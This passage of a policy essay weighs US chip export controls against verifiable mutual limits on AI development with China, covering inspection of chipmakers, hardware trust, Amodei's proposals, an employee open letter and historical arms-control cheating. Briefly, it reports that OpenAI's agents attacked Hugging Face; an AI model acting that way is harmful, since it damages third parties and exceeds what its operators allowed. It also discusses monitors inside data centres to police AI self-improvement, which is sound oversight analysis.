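Koopmanschap and Barten's plan for tracking new chips relies on the few foreign companies that make advanced chips, fast memory and lithography machines. But the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and memory maker CXMT do not have to report their output to a foreign inspector.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Inspectors would know where to find SMIC's factories, but they would need Beijing's permission to count their output. Under the plan, a factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. Beijing built the industry partly to escape American pressure, so it would be very reluctant to risk a shutdown.

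Even a small inspection error would matter. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make chips equal to about 750,000 H100s in 2026. If inspectors missed 1% of them, the equivalent of 7,500 H100s would go uncounted, too few for satellites to find reliably. At full speed, those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about a day and a half.

Inspectors would also have to trust the hardware. American officials would doubt any security feature that Huawei built into a chip, and Chinese officials already distrust Nvidia's. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. External taps and sensors would avoid some of this problem, because experts from both countries could build and examine them together.

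Denying China chips gives Washington more time to react to cheating now, but over the years it increases the share of China's compute that foreigners can't count. That is another reason for Washington to seek a cap early, if it wants one.

### Who wants both policies?

The best-known case for combining mutual limits with chip denial is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei was convinced partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedded evaluators, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with China.

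The New Indian Express describes four levels of coordination with China in Amodei's essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, modelled on the SALT agreements. But Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop unauthorised distillation, and keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Sullivan used almost the same phrase in 2022. The year before the essay, Amodei told ChinaTalk that fearing a race and supporting the controls "aren't really opposed".

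The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" made a more limited request. According to the text quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development, in case governments needed them. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagree about chip controls could support the request. The letter was published in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

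In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress and their colleagues recommend both extending the American lead and developing verification technology. They argue that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Their list also includes preparing for diplomacy, so they treat the lead partly as a means to an agreement. They do not say what Washington should give up to get one.

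#### Chips in return for verified conduct

Other proposals would ease chip restrictions as part of a deal. Under Belfield's plan, countries would gain access to advanced chips by accepting certified oversight. This would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits and, later, security features in the chips themselves. The plan still aims to keep an American advantage, since it also includes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models.

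Baker and colleagues suggest that if sellers could verify how buyers used exported chips, Washington might not need to ban sales to whole countries. American companies could then sell more without helping foreign armies. If the technology worked, it would answer Sullivan's complaint that nobody could enforce a condition on how China used a chip.

Mutual limits may be easiest to try on rented chips, because monitoring a data centre in Malaysia would not require Beijing to admit inspectors to China. BIS could license large rentals to Chinese laboratories that let monitors check their training runs and run safety tests. The trial would be small, and Beijing might forbid its companies to take part, but either side could stop it without losing much.

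Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubt that Beijing will agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that Washington should threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The method resembles the chip controls, but the purpose differs because the threat has to end if China agrees.

### Does denial rule out trust?

Amodei's critics think his two aims conflict. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Beijing's state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook "packed with containment provisions targeting China". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a response to one of his earlier essays, says he ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and lead to an arms race neither wanted.

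The New Indian Express cites a game-theoretic preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the preprint's cases, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. That case ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of danger with Beijing would do more to bring about a mutual pause than tighter chip controls would. Yet by the newspaper's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with China.

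This criticism is strong against an agreement that depends on goodwill, but weaker against one that both sides can check. The United States and the Soviet Union denied each other technology throughout the Cold War and still limited their missiles. Beijing has also kept talking about AI while the controls tightened. But denial may rule out the first big step towards inspection, because Beijing would have to reveal where its chips are to the government trying to take them away. An amnesty for smuggled chips that China declares under a treaty would reduce Beijing's fear of losing them.

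Verification is a separate problem for Amodei's plan. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing left out underground tests because countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. SALT limited missiles that satellites could count. But a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. A speed limit on AI self-improvement would therefore need monitors inside the data centres on both sides.

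### Would China cheat?

Sceptics of arms control, such as Dodge, argue that America's adversaries break agreements when it suits them. In China's case they can point to the 2015 promise by Xi and Barack Obama not to support hacking to steal trade secrets. American officials later accused China of breaking it. The Soviet record is worse, since Moscow signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme for making them.

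The biological weapons convention had no inspections, which is why the Soviet programme could run for almost two decades before defectors exposed it. When the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the ABM Treaty, American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The risk of cheating is therefore a good reason to reject a cap on training runs that relies on China's word, but a weaker reason to reject a cap with inspectors.

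China would have the same worry about the United States. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their draft requires both to locate existing chips instead of relying on voluntary declarations. American companies hold most of the world's compute, so they could gain the most from a secret training run.

Denying chips gives the US some protection against Chinese cheating, because a country with fewer chips can do less with the ones it hides. That protection hardly matters for an agreement to report incidents. If Beijing hides an accident, Washington is no worse off than it would have been without the agreement, as long as it does not take silence as proof that nothing has happened.
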